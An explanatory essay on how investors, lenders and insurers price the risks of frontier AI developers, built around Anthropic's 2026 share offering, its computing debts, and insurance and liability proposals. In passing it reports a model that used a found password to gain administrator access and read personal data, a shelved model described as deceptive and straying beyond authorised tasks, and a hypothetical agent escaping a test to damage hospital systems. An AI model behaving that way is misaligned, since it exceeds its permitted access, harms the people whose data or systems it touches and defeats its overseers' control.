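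Mills reports that in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. An investor who had assumed that such incidents happened only in laboratory simulations would have learned something important from these disclosures.

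The risk factors also help protect Anthropic from lawsuits. US courts often dismiss a suit over a disappointing forecast if the company gave specific warnings alongside it, so a company that has warned of nearly everything is hard to sue. The protection is weaker when a company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, for repeating general warnings about security after it had discovered a flaw in its Google+ social network. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to admit past failures, which is also useful to investors. This probably helps explain why Anthropic states that people have been able to defeat its safeguards and may be able to again.

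Disclosing risks can also hurt a developer in court. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic lists its own public statements about AI risk as a danger, because opponents could use them against it in litigation. If a developer describes exactly how a model might kill someone, a plaintiff can more easily show that the developer foresaw the harm. This gives companies a reason to describe dangers broadly and avoid numbers.

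Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gave in to a similar temptation. He argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem, and downplays the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Anthropic's wording supports his point about style. It writes that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, but does not say whether its management shares those concerns.

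An investor can learn from the prospectus which kinds of failure have occurred and how each might hurt the company, but not whether the yearly chance of ruin is nearer 0.1% or 2%. That difference amounts to a third of the company's value in the valuation table. Anthropic may have no reliable estimate, but it could have published the number of serious incidents per quarter or the results of standard tests over time, which would have let investors see whether the risk was rising. This would have taken a few pages and been more informative than several thousand more words of warnings.

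### Three ways that model behaviour reached the business in 2026

A developer can lose money from a model's behaviour without a catastrophe. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

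OpenAI lost whatever it had spent on a model it could not sell, and it went at least several weeks without a new one. Such a gap can reduce sales because customers switch quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of that slowdown to customers who disliked several versions of its Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. According to Franzen, 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from usage-based sales, which customers can cut without breaking a contract. A developer whose model fails its safety tests must therefore choose between losing sales now and risking a larger loss later.

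Governments can also take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this and other interventions amount to a licensing system in practice, although the administration's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

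Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the two models had brought in 25% of that and no customer had switched to an older Claude model, a 19-day withdrawal would have cost about $600 million in revenue. Operating profit for the quarter was $974 million. Many customers probably did switch, so the real loss may have been much smaller. The quarter was still Anthropic's first profitable one, which suggests that it can survive a short withdrawal. An investor would worry more about a long one, or about customers who decided they needed a second supplier. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models creates a similar danger. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of the dispute.

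Anthropic chose the third interruption itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security and safeguards. Its current models remain on sale (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

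The valuation formula gives a rough estimate of the delay's cost. If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future cash flow by six weeks, the company would be worth about 1.1% less at a 10% required return, or $16 billion at the offering price. That is probably too high, because existing models would keep earning money, though it leaves out any customers lost to competitors. If the yearly chance of ruin was 1%, the delay would pay for itself by permanently lowering that chance to 0.95%. Shareholders could therefore support the delay on financial grounds if they believed the extra weeks would reduce the risk even slightly, as long as the reduction lasted.

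### Have investors priced the danger?

Investors had more than three weeks to read the risk factors before Anthropic priced its shares, and the professionals among them have strong incentives to judge those risks correctly. Some hesitated. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". PitchBook had written in June of a risk premium in the offering price, meaning that buyers would pay less because of a particular danger. On this view, the price of $1.5 trillion already allows for the risks.

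But Hobbs and PitchBook were mainly discussing business risks, not what a model might do. Hobbs mentioned the size of the market and whether Anthropic could keep competitors out, and PitchBook's premium reflected the company's dependence on a few suppliers. Analysts have assessed these risks at hundreds of companies. Nobody has comparable experience with a developer whose model causes a disaster, and investors may give little weight to an event that has never happened.

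Chakravorti suggests that shareholders could also be overlooking costs that other people now bear. Anthropic lists harms to the public only where they might become a cost to the company, but he argues that shareholders could eventually bear those other costs too. New liability rules could shift the costs to them, for example, as could lawsuits that take years to develop. Tobacco and asbestos companies sold profitably for decades before their largest legal bills arrived.

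The way shares trade may also favour optimists. The offering covered only about 6% of the company, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for all of it. Hobbs could decline to buy, but to push the price down he would have to sell shares he already owned or borrow some to sell, and borrowing can be expensive soon after an offering. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when investors disagree and cannot easily bet against a share, its price reflects the optimists' views. His argument fits Anthropic's first weeks of trading well, but should apply less as early investors and employees become free to sell.

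The risk of human extinction might not affect the share price even if every investor believed in it. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's article on the risk factors. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be about 0.5% to 1.4% a year, which would cut the value in the formula by roughly 12% to 27%. But an investor could not escape this risk by selling Anthropic and buying a railway, because extinction would make the railway's shares worthless too. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to the risk of extinction, though they should reflect the risk of disasters that would ruin a developer but not other companies.

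No one can read the market's estimate of a smaller catastrophe directly from the share price either. Investors who expect 6% growth and no disasters could arrive at the same $1.5 trillion valuation as investors who expect slightly more than 7% growth and a 1% chance of ruin each year. Price reactions to news are more informative. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after Amodei announced the training delay, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss, and some may have welcomed a safer company.

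Safety alone probably doesn't explain the 7% rise. If investors had assumed a 1% yearly chance of ruin, they would have had to believe that it had fallen permanently to about 0.7%, which is a large reduction to expect from six weeks of work and some reassigned staff. Rumours had also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and investors may have taken them as a sign of a stronger model. A serious incident disclosed on a day with no other news about the company would better show how much its shareholders care about what its models do.

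## Borrowing to build data centres and buy chips

A lender gets no share of a developer's success, so it cares mainly about getting its money back. It looks for revenue steady enough to cover the payments, collateral it could sell, or a guarantor that would pay in the borrower's place. Frontier developers can offer little steady revenue or collateral, so larger companies have often supplied the guarantee.

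### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 10 November, puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. The table uses the dates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) and spreads each sum evenly over its period.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
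| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at a yearly rate. That would not quite cover the first row, and it would have to grow by more than 70% to cover the second, before the company paid any staff. But the company is in no immediate danger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September. With the proceeds of its share sales, it could pay for computing into 2029 without any revenue. Contracts worth about $186.2 billion also have conditions or termination rights, so Anthropic may never owe all of that money.

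Published totals vary because they count different contracts, some of which overlap. One of the narrowest is the $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves the capacity idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity. Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, but either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. That flexibility helps Anthropic but makes the contract weak backing for a long-term loan to SpaceX.

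Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based sales, so its customers have committed to far less spending. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, or 15% of the commitments in the table's first row (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with minimum payments, which would give lenders more contracted revenue to rely on.

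Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are right, revenue has about a 1 in 10 chance of falling below that scenario. A shareholder could easily accept that risk, but a lender earning a few percentage points more than on a safe bond would want to know how far revenue could fall before Anthropic missed a payment.

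### A short record and a speculative rating

Rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. Grades of BBB- and above count as investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds buy little debt rated lower. In June 2026 a smaller agency, KBRA, gave Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026), KBRA saw figures for revenue and adjusted operating income but not for free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. It estimated the missing figures and used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

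Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the three main credit rating agencies, had published no rating of Anthropic by 23 November. Radar Digital reports that bond managers expected a rating in the BB range, which would keep the company out of the $8.6 trillion investment-grade market. Bankers for Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed for higher ratings, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). Blackstone, an investment firm that lends against Anthropic's chips, had expected an investment-grade rating but told investors in October that it might be lower (EconoTimes, *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO*, 2026).

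Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, thought Anthropic's current debts were low enough for investment grade. He said the rating would depend on how the agencies viewed its payment schedule, its short operating history and its circular dealings with suppliers, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (2026). Under Anthropic's $15 billion bank credit line, the banks would release their guarantees and collateral if two of the main agencies rated the company investment grade. They would charge 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate at BBB- and 0.75 points at A.

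Large cloud companies can sell bonds without most of these arrangements. SpaceX, which owns a rocket business and the AI developer xAI, won investment-grade ratings from all three major agencies and sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026. CFi.CN reports that the bonds then fell in price, so buyers soon had paper losses despite the ratings.

### Chips as collateral

A lender to a company with a weak credit rating can ask for property it could seize if the company defaults. In 2023 CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, borrowed $2.3 billion from lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone, with its Nvidia chips as collateral. Chips lose value, though, because they wear out and newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

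If a company borrows $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and repays $1.6 billion a year, the lender's risk depends on how fast the chips lose value.

| End of year | Still owed | Chips' value if they lose 30% a year | Chips' value if they lose 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2 | $4.8 billion | $4.9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 3 | $3.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
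| 4 | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.3 billion |

The chips are always worth more than the debt at 30%, but never at 40%. The lender would also probably have to sell the chips at a bad time, because weak demand for AI could both bankrupt the borrower and lower the price of used chips. The lender can protect itself by lending less against each chip or demanding faster repayment, but both would require the borrower to find more money early on.

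In a chip lease, a separate company buys the chips and leases them to the AI developer. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced the first such deal for Anthropic in June 2026. The new company borrowed about $35 billion to buy chips that Google and Broadcom had developed. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the deal closed, describes several classes of debt, with Broadcom providing residual-value support for the senior classes. This means that if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for too little to repay the senior debt, Broadcom would help make up the shortfall.

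The senior debt paid 5.75%, according to *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026). About $4.4 billion of junior debt, which lacked Broadcom's support and depended directly on Anthropic, paid about 8.5%. KBRA rated this junior debt BB+.

In October Broadcom announced a second deal, for $63 billion. Earlier that month Bloomberg had reported a plan for $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, according to EconoTimes. Junior debt would make up 30% of the planned $60 billion, compared with about 13% in the first deal. The larger share may mean either that lenders had become more willing to rely on Anthropic alone or that Broadcom wanted to limit its own exposure.

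### Buildings with one main tenant

A data centre outlasts the chips inside it, but it may be in a remote place and have more power and cooling than any other local business could use. If its only tenant leaves, the owner has to find another company that needs hundreds of megawatts.

Meta kept the debt for Hyperion, its giant data centre site in Louisiana, off its own balance sheet by putting the project into a separate company in October 2025. Funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl own 80% of the company and Meta owns 20%. Investors lent about $27 billion by buying bonds that run until 2049 and pay 6.58%, roughly a percentage point more than Meta's own bonds. Meta can leave after the first four years of its lease, but it promised to cover part of any fall in the site's value if it leaves within 16 years. S&P rated the bonds A+ because of Meta's promises.

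A developer with a weaker rating needs someone else to make such a promise. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, plans to borrow about $5 billion to build a 401-megawatt data centre for Anthropic in Kentucky. Anthropic has signed 20-year leases worth about $19 billion, or $950 million a year. TeraWulf's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $45 million (智东西, *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建*, 2026). Lenders are therefore relying on Anthropic's rent, which Google has agreed to back until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating (Faisal, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, 2026).

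The planned bonds are still high-yield, meaning below investment grade. A promise to cover rent is worth less than a promise to repay the bonds, because a tenant normally owes nothing until the building is ready. In October 2025, TeraWulf issued $3.2 billion of secured bonds at 7.75% for a campus in New York State, where Google had backed leases by Fluidstack, a young computing company. At the same rate, interest on the Kentucky bonds would be about $390 million a year. Anthropic's rent would be more than twice that, but TeraWulf could collect it only after finishing the buildings.

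Power contracts add to the mismatch. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out. Some of these contracts make Anthropic bear fuel costs without a cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre operator's power purchases. A lender to a gas plant built for one of these sites has to trust that Anthropic, or a replacement, will still need the electricity long after today's chips have been scrapped.

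### What a guarantee does to the risk

Suppose a bank lends $10 billion to the owner of a data centre whose only tenant has a 3% chance of defaulting each year. If the tenant defaults, the bank recovers 40% of the loan and loses $6 billion. Its expected loss is 3% of $6 billion, or $180 million a year.

Now suppose that a cloud company with a 0.1% yearly chance of default fully guarantees the payments. The bank loses money only if the guarantor also fails, so its expected loss falls to $6 million, and the guarantor takes on the other $174 million. The $6 million figure assumes that the tenant always fails when the guarantor does. If their failures were independent, the bank's expected loss would be only $180,000. Under the first assumption, the bank can charge about 1.74 percentage points less, even though the tenant is just as likely to default as before.

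As a rough comparison, the junior debt in the first chip-lease deal paid 2.75 percentage points more than the debt with Broadcom's support. Part of that gap compensates junior lenders for being repaid after other lenders, and part rewards them for accepting uncertainty, so it is not a direct estimate of Anthropic's chance of default. Its direction and rough size still fit the example.

Alphabet, Google's parent, had guaranteed $48.0 billion of other companies' data-centre leases by 30 September 2026, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and had promised $27.7 billion more (Sean, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, 2026). One lease guarantee supports a reported $15 billion bank loan to Nexus Data Centers, which is building for Anthropic (MediaPost, *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers*, 2026).

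*Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantees as a way for Google to sell its AI chips, which need somewhere to run. If a tenant defaults, Google can also take over the space and use it itself, whereas a bank that seized an empty data centre would have to find a user. Google might therefore lose much less than $174 million a year on a guarantee like the one in the example.

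### Suppliers that pay their customers

Amazon has instead supported Anthropic by investing in it. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, $5 billion immediately and the rest as Anthropic met milestones, according to inter.capital. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Anthropic could borrow another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Alphabet through convertible notes, CFi.CN reports.

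Lenders worry when a supplier invests in its own customer, because the supplier's own money then pays for some of its sales. Amazon's new investment in Anthropic could cover at most a quarter of the $100 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. The rest has to come from other investors or paying customers, so the arrangement is only partly circular. A lender to Amazon should probably still treat Anthropic's promise as less certain than the same promise from a company that Amazon does not finance.

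Circular dealing also makes a guarantor most likely to have to pay when it can least afford to. If Anthropic failed, Alphabet would lose the value of its shares in the company and much of the $121.3 billion that Anthropic has committed to Google, and in the same year it would have to pay rent on the buildings it had guaranteed. If demand for AI fell generally, those buildings would also be less useful to Google. Alphabet could absorb much of this loss, but the example's 0.1% chance of default would be too low.

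### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. It expects the largest cloud companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It also expects the need for finance to grow in 2027.

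The Bank of England estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have just over $4 trillion in total debts and other commitments, including leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that may never require a payment. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, stresses that this is not a forecast of losses. Adding Anthropic's $900.9 billion to the total would double-count the rent that Anthropic owes and Google guarantees.

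Borrowing is also becoming more expensive for everyone. Government bond yields in several advanced economies have reached their highest levels in nearly two decades. The Bank attributes this partly to energy prices and government debt, and says demand for capital to build AI may also be pushing up interest rates worldwide. On $5 billion of bonds, each extra percentage point of interest costs a builder like TeraWulf $50 million a year.

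### How much of lenders' caution is about the models?

Lenders and their advisers mostly explain their caution in terms of money and equipment. Trzcinka mentioned payment schedules and suppliers. The Bank of England cites doubts about how quickly companies can build data centres and how much the investment will earn. The Bank also discusses incidents in which developers failed to control AI agents, but it treats them as cyber and operational risks, separately from its warning about debt.

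Meta, Google and SpaceX all train frontier models that could do harm, yet all three borrow at investment grade. They differ from Anthropic mainly in having other large businesses and, in Meta's and Google's case, many years of profits. This suggests that rating agencies do not regard model behaviour as a reason to refuse a good rating, although profits from those other businesses could also pay for damages that would ruin a smaller developer.

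The liabilities Anthropic has paid are small by comparison. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals about 2% of the computing commitments due in the next year. Lenders also usually require insurance on a building. Trout and colleagues note that construction froze when terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The new AI exclusions are less of an obstacle to building loans because they mainly affect liability policies, not cover for fire or storms.

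Demand, power and ageing chips therefore seem to account for most of lenders' caution, but nobody can calculate their exact share. A model's behaviour can also reduce demand. If a government withdraws a model, or a developer shelves one that failed its safety tests, the lender sees only lower revenue and a tenant that may struggle to pay. The 2.75-point gap in the chip-lease deal covers every reason Anthropic might default, from a price war to a catastrophic lawsuit, as well as the junior lenders' lower priority for repayment.

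Bonds that Anthropic sold without a guarantor would be better evidence of how lenders react to safety incidents than TeraWulf's bonds, because Google's promise protects TeraWulf's bondholders from much of what could go wrong at Anthropic. If the yield on Anthropic's bonds jumped after a serious safety incident while yields on other AI companies' bonds stayed the same, that would show lenders cared about the incident or its effect on sales.

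## Paying for losses larger than the developer and its insurers can bear

Lenders and shareholders can lose only what they put into a developer, but a disaster could cost the public far more. Trout and colleagues put the health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, and report that many experts fear AI could help terrorists start a pandemic. A developer held liable for a loss of that size would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, and its insurers would reach their coverage limits even sooner.

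### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Some of its victims then go unpaid. The company also has too little reason to be careful, because it pays nothing extra for harm beyond its means.

Suppose a developer has $150 billion, roughly what Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September 2026. Its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The developer can halve that risk by spending $300 million a year on a precaution.

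| Average per year | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $150 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $500 million | $75 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result | Gain of $200 million | Loss of $225 million |

Liability alone does not lead the developer to take the precaution, even if the courts hold it responsible for all the harm. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $600 billion to lose. If the harm were $10 trillion, the precaution would save society $5 billion a year but the developer only $75 million.

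This calculation counts only the money a developer has now. Trout (2025) objects in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the standard model ignores future profits and everything else a company would lose in bankruptcy. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion. If a disaster would wipe out that whole value, halving the risk is worth $750 million a year to shareholders, so they should want the precaution. For a developer worth $10 billion, the same reduction in risk would be worth only $5 million a year.

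Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could and that several start-ups could not. Anthropic was a doubtful case then, but it now has several times $20 billion in cash. To his surprise, Trout concluded that the judgment-proof problem was not the industry's main distortion. He worries more about the race for customers and about overconfident founders, who might take the same risks even if their companies had to keep $80 billion in reserve. His conclusion seems right for a $20 billion loss, but a $1 trillion loss could exceed what most developers are worth.

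### Requiring developers to buy insurance

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Trout both favour requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance. In principle, this solves the judgment-proof problem completely. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion would charge at least $1 billion a year. If it could see that the developer had taken the precaution, it could charge $500 million less, so the developer would spend $300 million on the precaution to get the discount.

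No insurer could write that policy. Trout puts the spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and that capital must also cover losses from fires, crashes and hurricanes. A $20 billion policy would make the precaution worth only $85 million to the developer, up from $75 million.

Trout therefore wants a mandate mainly to create an institution that studies catastrophic risk. His mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and would require about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and critical infrastructure failures. Insurers could not exclude those events, and developers could not use a captive insurer that covers only its owner. He contrasts this with a broad mandate for $100 million of general AI cover, under which insurers would sell ordinary policies that exclude catastrophes and the largest developers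 would insure themselves.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Governments would then have to encourage developers to insure one another, and threaten to make insurers cover the developers jointly if they did not. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the leading developers can afford.

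An insurance mandate also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably will not work without it. If courts would not make a developer pay for a disaster, its liability insurer would not have to pay either, and could charge even a careless developer very little. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a proposal from Weil that avoids this problem by combining strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

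A $2 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss. Supporters argue that even this much insurance gives someone outside the developer a financial reason to look for danger. For the same reason, Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory insurance to auditors chosen by the developer. The argument depends on how much insurers can make developers safer, since the policy itself would compensate very few victims.

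### Raising damages in smaller cases

Courts cannot collect $1 trillion from a bankrupt developer, but while a developer still has money, they could charge it for risking a loss that large. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes doing this in cases over smaller harms, through punitive damages that reflect the larger, uninsurable harm the developer risked.

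Suppose the carelessness that might cause the $1 trillion disaster also creates a 2% chance each year of a smaller incident, in which an AI agent escapes a test and does $100 million of damage to a hospital's computers. The developer's expected payments for the disaster fall $850 million a year short of the expected harm. Courts would have to add $42.5 billion of punitive damages to each hospital case to make up that shortfall on average. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the developer about $501 million a year, so it would spend the $300 million on it. The punitive damages would not compensate victims of the larger disaster, but the precaution would halve the chance of that disaster.

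Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four problems with the proposal:

- It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process.
- Small harms that reliably accompany the large risk may be hard to find.
- Courts' estimates of the connection would vary widely and leave out much of the available evidence.
- Developers would receive such a vague signal that they might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety.

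The constitutional problem looks serious. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in this example is 425 times the compensation. A legislature might have more freedom than a jury to set such a charge.

Developers could also learn to prevent only the small incidents. If a $50 million filter stopped every hospital case but did nothing about the disaster, the developer would avoid $852 million a year in damages and the public would lose its warning signs. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. With the filter available, the extra award should be close to zero. The rule is sensible, but a court applying it would have to estimate how well a filter would have prevented a disaster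 that never happened.

### Sharing the loss among developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Suppose five developers each agree to pay a fifth of any member's loss, up to a loss of $10 billion. A member that loses $10 billion receives $8 billion from the others, and in return promises to pay $2 billion whenever one of them loses that much. If one method of attack defeats all five models at once and each developer loses $10 billion, each ends up paying $10 billion, as it would have without the mutual.

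Trout and colleagues favour mutual insurers because the members have the expertise to watch one another and a motive to do so, since a careless member raises everyone's costs. A mutual can also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which US nuclear operators own. It insures the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a plant after an accident, for which regulators require at least $1.06 billion of cover per site.

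AI developers may cooperate less readily than nuclear utilities did. US nuclear utilities mostly sold power in separate regions when they set up their mutual insurer, so they could tell one another about their failures without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same business customers. Trout replies that an AI accident as notorious as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, so competitors would still have an interest in one another's safety.

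A government could also impose this kind of sharing by law. Under a proposal published by Lawfare, if one frontier company could not pay for a catastrophe, all the others would have to cover the rest. Their shares would depend on their riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Those measures are easy to check, but they reflect a developer's size better than its care, so a careful company with a large model could owe more than a reckless one with a smaller model.

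### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how an AI version would work. Investors would pay money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, the money would help pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended.

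The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a further four to six times that for taking a risk nobody understands well. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

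The bonds could also reward safety by charging developers more if an independent index gave their safeguards worse scores. These scores would have the same problems as other AI evaluations. The bonds would also need a clear trigger for payment. Waiting for a court award makes the payment accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, is faster, but the event might occur without a disaster or fail to occur during one. A trigger based on losses across the industry avoids arguments over which model was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

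Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because earthquakes rarely coincide with falling share prices. An AI disaster would probably hit AI shares at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that buyers could offset this by betting against technology shares, though that would reduce their return. It adds that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might equally mean that investors could not understand the bonds. Trout and colleagues are less hopeful about the market's size. Investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes this cover expensive, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

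### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the main precedent for combining these pieces. In the 1950s, utilities would not build reactors without protection against enormous claims, and insurers would not sell them enough coverage. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The table uses current amounts from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

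| Source of money | Who pays | Most it provides per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Liability policy for the site | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Payments collected after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% on those payments | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set sum |

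Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The pool pays the first $500 million, and the owners of all 95 reactors divide the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the owners would take two years to pay. After an accident that used up the whole $15.0 billion, they would take more than six.

The act also concentrates liability on the reactor's owner. If a faulty valve causes the accident, the owner still has to pay the public's claims, so the valve maker does not need its own nuclear insurance. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims can claim without a long dispute over who was careless. Other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers do not end up covering them unintentionally, which is known as silent cover.

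The private layer of nuclear insurance is cheap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for its $500 million policy, or 0.3% of the limit. Trout expects premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit for AI, which is at least 20 times as much per dollar of cover.

During the Three Mile Island accident, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the private insurance layer. No US accident has required the other reactor owners to contribute, so that part of the scheme is untested.

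Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because reactor owners would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause. The Congressional Research Service compares the limit with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors and reportedly cost the public over $90 billion. The limit for a US accident at three reactors on one site would be $47.8 billion. If that accident did as much damage as Fukushima, victims would have to bear the other $42 billion or so unless Congress paid. Supporters answer that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later or not at all, and that the scheme has cost taxpayers little. Both sides can be right, because a free promise to pay for a rare disaster costs nothing in most years but is valuable to the company that receives it.

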